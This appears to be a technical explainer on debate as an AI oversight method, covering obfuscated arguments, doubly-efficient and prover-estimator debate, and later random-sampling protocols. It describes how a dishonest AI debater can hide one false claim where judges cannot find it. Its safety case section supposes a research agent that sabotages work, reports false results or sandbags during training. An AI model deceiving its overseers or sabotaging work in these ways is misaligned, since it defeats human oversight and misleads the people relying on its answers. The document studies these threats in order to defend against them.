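The assertions "A" and "if A, then F" together imply F, which is false. If A is true, the second assertion is false. If A is false, the first assertion is false and the second counts as true, since in logic an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So exactly one of the two is false, and someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't say which.

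The debater then defends A in the same way, using a new claim B. The two assertions are "if B, then A" and "if that whole statement is true, then A". Both are true if A is true, but if A is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. The debater likewise defends the second of the original assertions, using another claim, C. The argument now has four parts, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Ten rounds produce 1,024 final claims, exactly one of which is false.

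The debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should help support the answer once assumed. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to make the false answer easy to defend.

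### What happened in the physics debates

As far as the team could tell, it could write such arguments for every physics question it was studying, including puzzles about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The team knew of no easy way to find the flaw except to look at every claim. At the early splits, nobody could tell which half of the argument contained the flaw.

Length and complexity didn't distinguish these arguments from honest ones, because honest arguments were long too. The team partly wrote out two honest arguments for comparison, and each had about 30 claims with less than half of it expanded. The debaters' largest disagreement over a final claim was almost 100 per cent versus 96 per cent.

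A gap of four percentage points matters when every claim has to be true. If 30 independent claims each have a 96 per cent chance of being true, there is a 29 per cent chance that all of them are. At 99 per cent each, the chance is 74 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it is 97 per cent. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a final claim to side with the honest debater on it, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask.

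They also explained why expertise helps so little in finding the flaw. Someone who has solved hundreds of physics problems may see the answer at once, using concepts and instincts that a layperson lacks. An argument for a layperson has to do without those concepts, so it is much longer and looks nothing like the expert's own reasoning. The expert can be right to be 90 per cent sure of the answer and still be bad at finding the mistake in such an argument.

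The evidence for this is informal. In 2021 Barnes told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can do this. The team had written and looked over a number of these arguments and concluded that a debater could get good at making them with practice, but it had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Barnes thought she might notice something fishy about an argument in mechanics, but would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like in quantum physics. Despite the limited evidence, she described debate as "significantly less powerful than we were hoping".

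### Does the objector have to name the step?

A debate needs a rule on whether "one of these steps is wrong" counts as an objection. The table shows the result under each possible rule for an argument with 1,024 final claims, all of which have to be true.

| Rule | True argument, dishonest objector | False argument, honest objector who can't find the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| "One of these steps is wrong" is enough | The claimant has to prove all 1,024 claims | The claimant has to prove all 1,024 claims, and fails |
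| The objector must name the step | The objector names a true claim and loses | The objector guesses, and almost always loses |

An objector who can claim that an argument is flawed without saying where has practically no burden of production. OpenAI's 2019 rules require the objector to name the flawed step, a burden that an honest objector can't meet when neither side can find the flaw.

*Burdine* can require an employer to give a specific reason for dismissing someone because the employer knows the reason. But even an honest objector facing an obfuscated argument cannot make its objection more specific, because it cannot find the flaw.

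Moving the burden of persuasion doesn't help. If the claimant loses whenever doubt remains, a dishonest objector can defeat long arguments that are true. If the objector loses instead, obfuscated arguments win. The judge would need some way to tell the two kinds of argument apart, but they look almost the same to her. In both cases she sees a long argument, one debater who says the chance of a flaw is small enough to trust it, and another who says it isn't. Checking individual claims rarely helps, because any claim she checks is true if the argument is honest and almost certainly true if it isn't.

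She learns little from checking claims at random. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that all 1,024 claims are true and a 50 per cent chance that exactly one is false. If she checks one claim and finds it true, her confidence in the argument rises to 50.02 per cent. If she checks 100 different claims and finds them all true, it rises to 52.6 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure, she has to check 971 of them, so the debate saves her almost no work.

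### One false claim among 1,024

An objector that can't tell which half of an argument contains the flaw can only guess. If one of 1,024 final claims is false, it has to guess the correct half ten times in a row, which has a probability of (½)¹⁰, or one in 1,024. Repeating the debate is less efficient than checking every final claim. It takes 3,067 debates with random choices to have a 95 per cent chance of finding the false claim, while reading through all the claims takes at most 1,024 checks.

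The odds improve quickly if the argument contains more errors.

| False claims among 1,024 | Chance of reaching one in a single random debate | Debates needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3,067 |
| 10 | 1% | 306 |
| 100 | 10% | 30 |
| 256 | 25% | 11 |

A dishonest claimant will prefer to make only one error, which is enough when the conclusion needs every claim to be true. When a conclusion can survive a few errors, the claimant must make many to reach a false one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on a question support it. The claimant says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half support it, so the claimant must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those it counted as supporting. An objector who picks one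 of these supposedly supporting papers at random has at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error, without knowing where the errors are.

If every split in a debate five levels deep gave at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false subclaim at random, random choices would reach a false final claim at least once in 4⁵ = 1,024 debates on average. That is no better than choosing at random between two halves ten times, but the argument can be far larger. With 99 papers or other subclaims at each split, it would have about 9.5 billion final claims.

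Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if examining parts of it at random would find a flaw if it were wrong. The argument must therefore be either small or robust enough to be correct unless it contains many flaws. They believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind. The protocols proposed in 2025 and 2026 both rely on robust arguments.

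A score penalty for objecting doesn't solve the problem by itself. After 2019 the team added a rule under which a debater gives up a small part of its score to choose where the debate goes next. An objector that knows where the flaw is gives up points a few times, reaches the flaw, wins, and recovers what it lost. One that attacks a sound argument keeps losing points and never finds a flaw. But an honest objector facing an obfuscated argument is hardly better off than a dishonest one facing a sound argument, because it gives up points for ten choices and wins about one time in 1,024.

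### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoid the problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* by giving up recursion. The claimant must write out every step before the objector responds. "Doubly-efficient" means that neither the judge nor the debater arguing for the right answer needs an unreasonable amount of computation.

The protocol applies to any task that somebody could describe as a set of instructions. One of their examples is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Most steps are routine, but some need human judgement, such as deciding whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. A debate about the result has three stages:

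1. The claimant carries out the instructions and writes down the result of every step. Where a step needs human judgement, it predicts what a person would say.
2. The objector names one step that it says is wrong, and the earlier results on which that step depends.
3. The judge reads only those lines and checks the step, asking for at most one human judgement. The claimant wins if the step is right and loses if it is wrong.

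The objector still has to name the flawed step, but it now has a way to find it. It carries out the same instructions itself and compares the two records until it reaches a line that differs, much as an honest party does on Arbitrum.

This also stops the RSA-2048 trick. A claimant that says a range of numbers contains no factor has to show its work for the whole range, and testing the candidates one by one would take more lines than any computer could write. If a false argument is short enough to write out, the objector can check all of it. Otherwise, the claimant has failed to meet its burden of production. An honest claimant can meet that burden by writing out the primality test in full.

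The work is divided very unevenly. For a task with T steps:

| Participant | What it does | How the work grows |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Carries out and records every step | Slightly faster than T |
| Honest objector | Repeats the steps to look for an error | Slightly faster than T |
| Judge | Reads the location of one step and a few results | With the logarithm of T |
| Person whose judgement the judge asks for | Answers one question at most | Not at all |

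The judge needs to read so little because the objector searches for the flaw and the judge checks only the step it points to. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits the judge has to read when the computation consists of simple logical operations. For 1,048,576 operations, the judge reads 23 bits, of which 20 identify the disputed operation, two give its inputs and one gives its output. Doubling the size of the computation doubles what the claimant writes but adds only one bit to what the judge reads.

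People don't always agree, so a second version of the protocol has the claimant predict how opinion would divide. The claimant might predict that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in a particular study. If the objector disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people, and the claimant loses if their answers differ too much from its prediction. The honest side wins at least 60 per cent of the time, and repeating the debate improves those odds.

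The sample size depends on how much a small error in individual judgements can change the final result. If one person answers a survey differently, the average hardly moves, but the number of people who said yes switches between odd and even. For a question like the second, the protocol saves no work. Even in favourable cases, the sample size in the published proof is in the millions. The proof establishes that this number doesn't have to grow with the length of the argument, but not that collecting such a large sample is practical.

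Both versions also assume that debaters can predict human judgements accurately, and that people can judge each step correctly or are at least right on average. The paper leaves open what happens if people are systematically wrong about some questions.

### When the argument is too long to write

The main limit of the approach is that the claimant's work grows with the length of the full argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that writes software. The system would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. With recursive debate, it would only have to explain the part the objector disputed.

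Barnes had already conceded this limit when a reader of *Debate update* suggested that both sides write out their arguments in full at the start. She agreed that this would work and said it was close to how she imagined people would run debates in practice. But it works only for questions whose arguments are short enough to write down. In complexity theory terms, this restriction shrinks the set of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems where someone can supply a solution and a program that uses random numbers can check it in polynomial time.

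An AI system may know things for which no short argument exists. During training, it might pick up a rule of thumb because the rule worked on millions of examples. It can apply the rule quickly, but justifying the rule to a person could mean going back through the examples. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about the doubly-efficient protocol, considers a case in which the argument that people can check is about as long as the system's training data.

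The obvious response, bringing some recursion back, shortens the debate but can leave a false step that neither side can find. Suppose a system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and explaining each step to a person takes another 1,000. The full argument has a million steps. In a debate with two levels, the claimant writes its own 1,000 steps, the objector picks one, and the claimant explains only that one, for a total of 2,000 steps. But if the claimant lies at the first level about something neither side can work out, one of its 1,000 answers is false and nobody knows which. To be sure of finding it, the objector has to go through all 1,000 explanations, which brings the total back to a million.

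The same post explores a way for the objector to show that the claimant is bluffing. In the factoring example, the objector picks two large primes, multiplies them, and gives the product to a fresh copy of the claimant that hasn't seen the debate. If the copy says that some range contains no factor when one of those primes is in it, the objector can prove the lie.

This is similar to Truebit's planted errors and has a similar weakness. The planted problem has to look just like the real ones, or the claimant will recognise it and admit that it doesn't know the answer. For some problems, including certain puzzles built from cryptographic functions, making a convincing fake with its solution is as hard as solving a real one. A claimant could also say "I don't know" to every planted problem. For that to count against it, the objector would have to show that the planted problems are about as hard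 as the ones in the debate. In the discussion below the post, one of its authors admitted that they didn't know how to define that similarity usefully.

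## Prover-estimator debate: the claimant must locate the error

In prover-estimator debate, the objector only has to say how likely each step of an argument is to be wrong, which it can do without finding the flaw. The claimant splits a claim into subclaims, and the objector gives a probability for each. The claimant must then pick a subclaim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the protocol in June 2025 and corrected one of its central definitions in July 2026.

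Under OpenAI's 2019 rules, an objector who named the wrong step lost the debate. In prover-estimator debate, the claimant has to locate an error in the objector's probabilities. If neither side can find anything wrong, a false claim earns the claimant nothing, so the claimant bears both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion.

### The rounds and the rewards

A debate with *d* splits runs as follows:

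1. The claimant says whether the main claim is true, and the objector gives a probability that it is.
2. The claimant says whether the objector's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. The objector gives probabilities for the subclaims. These have to cover combinations too, such as the chance that two subclaims are both false.
4. A random draw turns these probabilities into a yes or no for every subclaim. A rule agreed in advance, such as "all must be true" or "most must be true", then gives a yes or no for the claim itself.
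5. The claimant picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim as the current claim.
6. After *d* splits, human judgement settles the last claim. A copy of the claimant that has seen none of the debate supplies the evidence for it, so the claimant can't change its evidence to suit the route the debate took.

At each split the claimant earns

ρ⁻ᵏ × s × (m − p).

Here *p* is the probability the objector gave the claim before the split, and *k* is the number of splits left, including the current one. The claimant's prediction is *s*, which is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The value of *m* is 1 if the drawn answers make the claim true and 0 otherwise. For the last claim, *k* is 0 and *m* is the human's answer. The objector loses whatever the claimant earns.

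Suppose the objector gave a claim a 70 per cent chance, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply 95 per cent. A claimant who said "too low" gains 0.25 on average, multiplied by the weight ρ⁻ᵏ, while one who said "too high" loses the same amount. The objector is therefore penalized for contradicting itself only if the claimant correctly predicts whether its estimate was too low or too high.

There is also a small opening reward. A random draw turns the objector's first probability into a yes or no, and the claimant earns 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ if the result matches its own answer. The number ρ is the stability of the argument, and a lower ρ means a more robust one. With ρ = 4 and three splits, the weights are:

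| Stage | What the objector's probability has to agree with | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | The claimant's answer | 1/256 |
| First split | The objector's probabilities for the subclaims | 1/64 |
| Second split | The same, one level down | 1/16 |
| Third split | The same, one level further down | 1/4 |
| Last claim | Human judgement | 1 |

### One false subclaim among ten

Suppose a dishonest claimant defends a false claim by splitting it into ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither side can tell which, just as neither could find the factors of RSA-2048. If the false subclaim is then split the same way in a second round, an objector who had to name the false step in each round would have to guess, and would be right both times in only one debate in 100 on average.

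In prover-estimator debate, the objector gives a probability of zero to a main claim that depends on all ten of its subclaims being true. It says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 90 per cent chance of being true. It couldn't treat the subclaims as independent, because they would then have a 35 per cent chance of all being true, which would contradict the zero probability it gave the main claim.

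The claimant must now pick a subclaim. Nine times in ten it picks a true one, for which the objector's estimate of 90 per cent is 10 points too low; otherwise it picks the false one, for which the estimate is 90 points too high. Suppose the claimant says "too low" and splits the subclaim into ten parts, again hiding any flaw in one of them. The objector thinks the subclaim has a 10 per cent chance of being false, in which case one of the ten parts is false. It therefore gives each part a 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100 chance of being false, or a 99 per cent chance of being true.

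The claimant picks a part, says "too low" again, and a human judges it.

| Human's finding | How often | Claimant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The part is true | 99% | 1 − 0.99 = +0.01 |
| The part is false | 1% | 0 − 0.99 = −0.99 |

The average is zero, and it would also be zero if the claimant said "too high". The earlier rounds average zero too, because the objector's probabilities are consistent with one another. The opening reward is zero because the objector answered no and the claimant answered yes. The claimant therefore earns nothing on average by lying, even though the objector never found the flaw.

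If the argument were honest and the claimant knew that every part was true, the claimant would collect the 0.01 every time. An objector can say "one of these is wrong" without saying which, but it is still penalized for a false alarm in proportion to the doubt it puts on the part the claimant picks.

### How thinly an objector can spread its doubt

A dishonest objector will want to reject a true claim while putting as little doubt as possible on each subclaim. Stability measures how far it can go. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most δ in the objector's probabilities for the subclaims can change the implied probability of the claim by at most ρδ:

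error in the claim ≤ ρ × largest error in any subclaim.

In the earlier example, a claim counts as true if most studies support it. Suppose 40 out of 60 do, so at least ten of the 40 have to be wrong to overturn the claim. The objector can say that ten of the 40, chosen at random, are wrong. Each of the 40 then has a 25 per cent chance of being wrong, and the claim has no chance of being true. If all 40 are in fact right, the objector's probabilities are off by 25 points for each of these subclaims and by 100 points for the claim, so ρ = 4.

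If only 31 of the 60 studies support the claim, a single wrong study overturns it. The objector needs to put only about 3 per cent doubt on each, and ρ is 31. An argument with ten steps that must all be true has a ρ of 10.

The rewards grow by a factor of ρ at each split because a lie can shrink by the same factor. Suppose the main claim is true, the claimant is honest, ρ is 4 and there are three splits. The objector says the claim is certainly false, so the claimant doesn't get the opening reward of 1/256. To stay consistent, the objector has to be wrong by at least 1/4 about some subclaim at the first split, 1/16 at the second and 1/64 at the third. It can drop the lie at any point by giving honest probabilities, or keep it up until the human decides.

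| Where the lie ends | Objector's error by then | Weight | Claimant earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| First split | 1 | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| Second split | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| Third split | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| Human judgement | 1/64 | 1 | 1/64 |

The claimant earns 1/64 wherever the objector's lie ends, compared with 1/256 against an honest objector, so the objector loses 3/256 by lying. If every weight had stayed at 1/64, an objector who kept lying to the end would have lost only 1/4,096, a sixteenth of what it saved at the opening.

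### The correction of July 2026

The original definition of stability did not account for correlated errors. It covered only objectors whose probability for each subclaim was off by a limited amount, regardless of the answers to earlier subclaims. Under that restriction, many small errors seldom add up to a large one.

In the example of the 60 studies, suppose each of the 40 supporting studies has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong. Ten or more will be wrong about 0.5 per cent of the time, so the claim looks very safe. But the objector can instead say there is a 40 per cent chance that ten of the studies, chosen at random, are wrong together, and a 60 per cent chance that none is. Each study still has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, but the claim now fails 40 per cent of the time. The claimant can challenge the probability of only one study, so nothing in the debate tests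 whether the studies would fail together.

The corrected definition uses the overall probability of each subclaim and lets the objector link its errors in any way. Complexity theorists call this calculation fractional block sensitivity.

The change makes the requirement more realistic and the results less impressive. In the first version ρ was below 1, so errors shrank from the subclaims up to the claim. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary written for that version, said that enough independent evidence would always make an argument stable in this sense, through a kind of majority vote. Under the corrected definition, independent evidence can keep ρ low but can't make errors shrink, because the objector can always claim that the necessary errors occur together, which makes ρ at least 1 for any argument whose conclusion depends on its subclaims.

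### What the theorems guarantee

The completeness theorem concerns an honest claimant. If it can correctly answer every subclaim in its argument, and every split is ρ-stable, its expected reward is

E[V] ≥ 1/ρᵈ⁺¹.

This holds against any objector, however much computing power it has. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, the guaranteed reward is 1/4⁴ = 1/256.

Soundness limits what any claimant can earn. For every strategy the claimant might adopt, there is an objector that keeps the claimant's average reward over all questions to

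E[V] ≤ P(the claimant's answer is right)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η.

The allowance η can be arbitrarily small, but a smaller η requires more computation from the objector. Apart from η, a claimant that is always wrong earns nothing, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time earns at most 0.9/256. Soundness doesn't require a stable argument or an objector that can answer the subclaims.

The objector needs probabilities that the claimant can't tell from the truth. To prove that such probabilities exist, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with an objector that treats every combination of answers as equally likely. They then look for a test, built from the claimant's abilities, that reveals an average difference between these probabilities and the true answers. If there is one, they adjust the probabilities to reduce the difference and look again. They show that no such test remains after a limited number of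 adjustments, so the finished objector isn't too large.

Nobody could carry out this procedure, because each adjustment requires the true answers, which take exponential computation to find. The proof shows that a suitable objector exists, but training has to find it some other way.

The objector also has to know what the claimant knows. In the discussion below the 2025 summary, a reader asked what happens when the claimant can see where the flaw is and the objector can't. Irving replied that the two are meant to be the same model or similar models, and that a much stronger claimant could make arguments the objector can't handle. Such a claimant could place a false subclaim where the objector won't suspect it and steer the debate elsewhere.

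### Training for a reward of 1/256

A guaranteed reward of 1/256 is small next to the last-stage rewards, which can be close to 1 or −1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare their protocol with picking subclaims at random. With 60 subclaims at each split and three splits, random picks would reach a single hidden flaw once in 60³ = 216,000 debates. They estimate that their protocol gives a useful training signal after a number of debates proportional to ρᵈ, which is 64 in this example.

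Noise could make the number much higher. If the claimant's reward has a standard deviation of 0.1 across debates, it takes about 2,600 debates before an average of 1/256 is two standard errors above zero. The difference between a claimant that is always right and one that is right 90 per cent of the time is a tenth as large, so detecting it takes about 100 times as many debates.

Training also has to get very close to the best strategy. For ρ = 4 and three splits, the proof guarantees that the claimant's error rate is below 5 per cent if neither debater could raise its average reward by 1/25,600 or more by playing differently.

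In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe what they call the first end-to-end test of the protocol. They trained small Llama language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to debate questions about passages several thousand words long. Larger commercial models stood in for the human judge. With the smallest Llama model, the objector's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent and the claimant's reward was mostly negative. The larger Llama models did little better, and the 8-billion-parameter model took four days for 120 rounds of training.

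Guan and Hou say that the small scale doesn't fully explain the failure, and they blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way language models learn. Their evidence doesn't establish this. The smallest claimant's behaviour hardly changed during training, so it can't have learned a bad strategy from the incentives. The subclaims often had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The objector learned from a separate score for accurate probabilities instead of the protocol's own reward. The debates were also too shallow to include obfuscated arguments, and Guan and Hou acknowledge that they didn't test these. The protocol's incentives may still work for more capable models, but they haven't yet worked in any experiment.

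### True arguments that lose

Suppose an honest claimant has a true argument that splits each claim into ten subclaims, all of which must be true, and the debate uses ρ = 4. The objector says that exactly one subclaim is false and that it doesn't know which. It does the same at the next two splits, so its errors are 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. When the human finally judges a subclaim, the claimant earns 0.001. The objector saved 1/256, or about 0.004, by denying the main claim at the start, so it benefited from attacking a true argument.

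An honest objector would give the same probabilities for an obfuscated argument, so the protocol can't distinguish the two cases, and at this setting it defeats both arguments. Setting ρ to 10 would protect the honest argument but reduce the guaranteed reward to 1/10,000.

Barnes made this criticism in her comments on the 2025 summary. She admired the technical work but didn't think it should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In her view, the problem had always been distinguishing honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a protocol can easily be sound if it ignores every argument that might be obfuscated. She also pointed out that the stability requirement ruled out any proof in which every step has to be correct. The corrected definition allows such proofs but makes them resource-intensive, since ρ is then as large as the number of subclaims.

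Jacob Pfau of the UK AI Security Institute replied that the result should matter to most people who knew about obfuscated arguments, since many of them had presumably not realised that a protocol could stop these arguments from winning and leave only the problem of true arguments that lose. The two positions are compatible. Prover-estimator debate removes the reward for obfuscation, at least in theory, but it doesn't help an honest claimant whose only argument is fragile.

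How much this matters depends on how often true answers have stable arguments, which nobody has measured. Barnes thought counterexamples were easy to find but might be rare. She also thought the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and use debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence.

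### The objector's work, and a claimant that doesn't stand still

An objector has to consider every combination of true and false subclaims, and each extra subclaim doubles the number of combinations. In the corrected proof, the bound on the objector's size contains the factor 8 to the power *q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and has 55 digits for 60, so the proof offers no practical way to put all 60 studies into one split. The bound also grows with 1/η², and η has to be well below 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ for honesty to be the better strategy.

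Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that *q* is a small, fixed number. A trained model may need far less computation than the bound allows, and they leave open how much computation an objector needs. But a small *q* makes stability harder to achieve in one respect, because an argument with only three or four subclaims can't rest on dozens of separate pieces of evidence at once.

The soundness guarantee has two further limits. It holds only on average over questions, so a claimant could still profit from lying about a few unusual ones. The proof also builds the objector for one particular claimant, so if the claimant finds a new way to hide errors, the old objector may no longer be good enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training the objector several times for each change to the claimant, so it can catch up. Li and colleagues, whose later protocol guarantees soundness on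 each question, consider this kind of guarantee much weaker and harder to train for.

### What the UK safety case sketch takes from the protocol

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours at a time, and its developers then reset the data centre. The case consists of four claims:

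1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives correct answers nearly all the time.
3. The error rate stays low during use, because training continues.
4. The setting is one in which the remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

Buhl and colleagues based the sketch on prover-estimator debate shortly before that protocol was published. The first claim needs a proof that an objector can play well with only moderately more computing power than the claimant. The second needs a proof that debate reaches nearly the same answers as a hypothetical process, too large to run, in which the debaters write out every argument and counterargument and simulated human judges assess every branch.

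The word "nearly" makes stability relevant again, because debate only approximates the full process. The sketch also has to show that small disturbances wouldn't change the answers. Buhl and colleagues didn't know how to support this and left the space for evidence blank. The 2026 correction better defines what they need to show but offers no evidence that real research questions meet that definition.

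They regard stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety, arguing that the protocol returns no answer to an unstable question. The published protocol doesn't quite do this, because the claimant must always answer yes or no. Developers can instead observe the claimant's average reward, which stays below 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ if the claimant often gives wrong answers. They could infer from a low average that training had failed, but not which answers to discard.

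Another gap concerns ambiguous words, such as "between" in the debate about primes. A human who judges only the last claim wouldn't notice if a word had changed meaning during the debate. OpenAI's remedy, cross-examination, isn't part of prover-estimator debate, but Buhl and colleagues hope a later protocol will combine the two.

The sketch also needs assurance that the agent isn't deliberately avoiding strategies that would earn it more reward in training, and that human judges don't consistently make the same mistakes. There is no reliable way to establish the first, and Buhl and colleagues expect the second to be among the hardest parts of the case. They don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument from their sketch. UK AISI has based one of its research programmes on the missing pieces.

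## Checking subclaims at random: the protocol of October 2026

In the protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026, the objector doesn't have to know or estimate anything about the subclaims. At each split, it can either show that the argument is too fragile, in which case the claimant loses at once, or draw one subclaim at random for further debate. It gives no reason for doubting that subclaim and may not have one.

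### The rules

Before the debate, both sides agree on a rule for combining subclaims, as in prover-estimator debate, and on a limit for ρ, the measure of fragility. The claimant then answers the main question yes or no. Each split has three steps:

1. The claimant splits the current claim into *q* subclaims and answers yes or no to each. Under the agreed rule, these answers must produce the answer it has already given for the current claim. Otherwise it loses.
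2. The objector calculates ρ from the rule and the claimant's answers. If ρ is above the limit, the claimant loses.
3. If ρ is within the limit, the objector draws a subclaim, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate moves to that subclaim.

After *d* splits, a human judges the final claim. The claimant wins if its answer matches the human's.

No one has to meet a burden of production for a subclaim to be drawn at random. Someone who objects that an argument is too fragile must meet one, but can do so with arithmetic. The claimant bears the burden of persuasion on whichever final claim the draws reach. The protocol assumes that the human judge always answers yes or no, so it has no rule for cases where the judge is in doubt.

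### Measuring how fragile an argument is

Suppose the question is whether most of 99 published papers find that a drug works, and the claimant says that 66 of them do. The claimant must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66 for the answer to change, because that leaves 49, which is less than half. If the claimant had said 50, one error would be enough.

A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing the claimant's answers to all of them reverses the answer to the claim. With 66 supporting papers, any 17 of them form a sensitive block, and with 50, each one is a sensitive block by itself.

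Fractional block sensitivity, which is ρ, measures how much weight the sensitive blocks can carry without overloading any one subclaim. Each block B gets a weight w_B of zero or more, and the blocks that contain a given subclaim may weigh at most 1 together. The largest possible total is

ρ = max Σ w_B, where the weights of the blocks containing subclaim *i* add up to at most 1, for every *i*.

This is a linear program, a problem of making a sum as large or as small as possible within limits that are themselves sums. Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, and here the two have the same solution value. The dual puts weights on subclaims instead of blocks. Each subclaim *i* gets a weight tᵢ of zero or more, every sensitive block must weigh at least 1, and the total should be as small as possible:

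ρ = min Σ tᵢ, where the weights tᵢ in block B add up to at least 1, for every sensitive block B.

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) calls the first program a fractional packing and the second a fractional hitting problem, because the second program's weights have to "hit" every block.

One solution to the primal program spreads weight equally over every set of 17 of the 66 supporting papers. Each paper belongs to 17/66 of these sets, so the total weight can reach 66/17 before any paper carries more than 1. A solution to the dual gives each supporting paper a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 papers a weight of 0. Every sensitive block contains at least 17 supporting papers, so it weighs at least 1, and the total is again 66/17. The two totals are equal, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.88.

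The objector turns the dual weights into probabilities by dividing each one by the total:

pᵢ = tᵢ / Σ tⱼ.

| | 66 of 99 papers | 50 of 99 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting papers that must be wrong to overturn the claim | 17 | 1 |
| Dual weight of each supporting paper | 1/17 | 1 |
| ρ | 3.88 | 50 |
| Chance of drawing any one supporting paper | 1/66 | 1/50 |
| Chance of drawing a wrong one if the claim is false | At least 26% | At least 2% |
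| Result if the limit is 4 | The debate continues | The claimant loses |

To prove that the second argument is too fragile, the objector can list the 50 supporting papers as 50 separate blocks, each with a weight of 1. Anyone can then check by counting, without knowing anything about the drug, that each block would overturn the majority and that their total weight exceeds 4.

The probabilities can differ between subclaims. Suppose the claim also requires that the drug on sale is the one the papers tested. That subclaim is a sensitive block by itself, so it needs a dual weight of 1, and ρ rises to 1 + 66/17, or about 4.88. With a limit of 5, the objector would draw this subclaim 20 per cent of the time and each supporting paper 1.2 per cent of the time. If all 67 were equally likely, it would draw this subclaim only 1.5 per cent of the time.

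The calculation is easy for a majority vote because the supporting papers are interchangeable. For an arbitrary rule, the dual has one condition for every sensitive block of subclaims, and 99 subclaims have about 6 × 10²⁹ subsets. The calculation is therefore practical only if the rule has a simple structure or few subclaims.

### The chance of catching a false answer

Suppose the claimant has given a false answer to the current claim, and its argument has passed both checks. Let B be the set of subclaims it has answered wrongly. The proof that a random draw has a reasonable chance of landing in B takes three steps:

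1. B contains at least one subclaim, because correct answers to all the subclaims would have produced the correct answer to the claim.
2. B is a sensitive block, because correcting the answers in B changes the claimant's false answer into the true one.
3. The dual weights in B therefore add up to at least 1, while all the dual weights together add up to at most ρ. The chance of drawing from B is at least 1/ρ.

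If the draw lands in B, the claimant must defend another false answer, and the same reasoning applies at the next split. After *d* splits, the human judges a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

The objector doesn't need to know what B contains, or even whether the claimant is lying. Its probabilities depend only on the agreed rule and the claimant's answers, so the same method works against every claimant and on every question, which prover-estimator debate doesn't guarantee.

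With ρ = 4 and three splits, one run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer. Ten runs raise that minimum to only about 15 per cent.

| Splits | Minimum chance of catching a false answer in one run | Runs for a 95% chance | Final claims in the full tree (width 99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 11 | 99 |
| 2 | 6.3% | 47 | 9,801 |
| 3 | 1.6% | 191 | 970,299 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 3,067 | About 9.5 billion |

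The last column overstates the saving, because confirming a majority doesn't require the full tree. If 50 subclaims at each split turn out to be true, the rest don't matter, so three splits need at most 125,000 final claims. At five minutes each, judging those would still take more than 10,000 hours, compared with 16 hours for 191.

### Who pays for 191 runs

An honest claimant with a robust argument wins every run, whatever the objector does, but it still has to defend a path in each run. With three splits into 99 subclaims, the work is as follows.

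| Participant | One run | 191 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Answers 297 subclaims | Answers up to 56,727 |
| Objector | Calculates ρ and draws a subclaim three times | Does so 573 times |
| Human judge | Judges one final claim | Judges 191 |

The claimant can reduce its work by keeping the same argument and reusing earlier answers. If 66 subclaims at each split support the claim, the claimant needs at most 99 answers for the first split, 66 × 99 for the second and 191 × 99 for the third, or 25,542 in total.

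An honest claimant does more of this work than a dishonest one, because a debate about a true answer needs all 191 runs, while a debate about a false answer can stop as soon as the claimant loses a run. Even if the claimant's chance of losing each run is the minimum, 1 in 64, a debate about a false answer lasts about 61 runs on average. Honest parties on Arbitrum get their deposits back, but this protocol does not compensate a claimant for runs that find no error.

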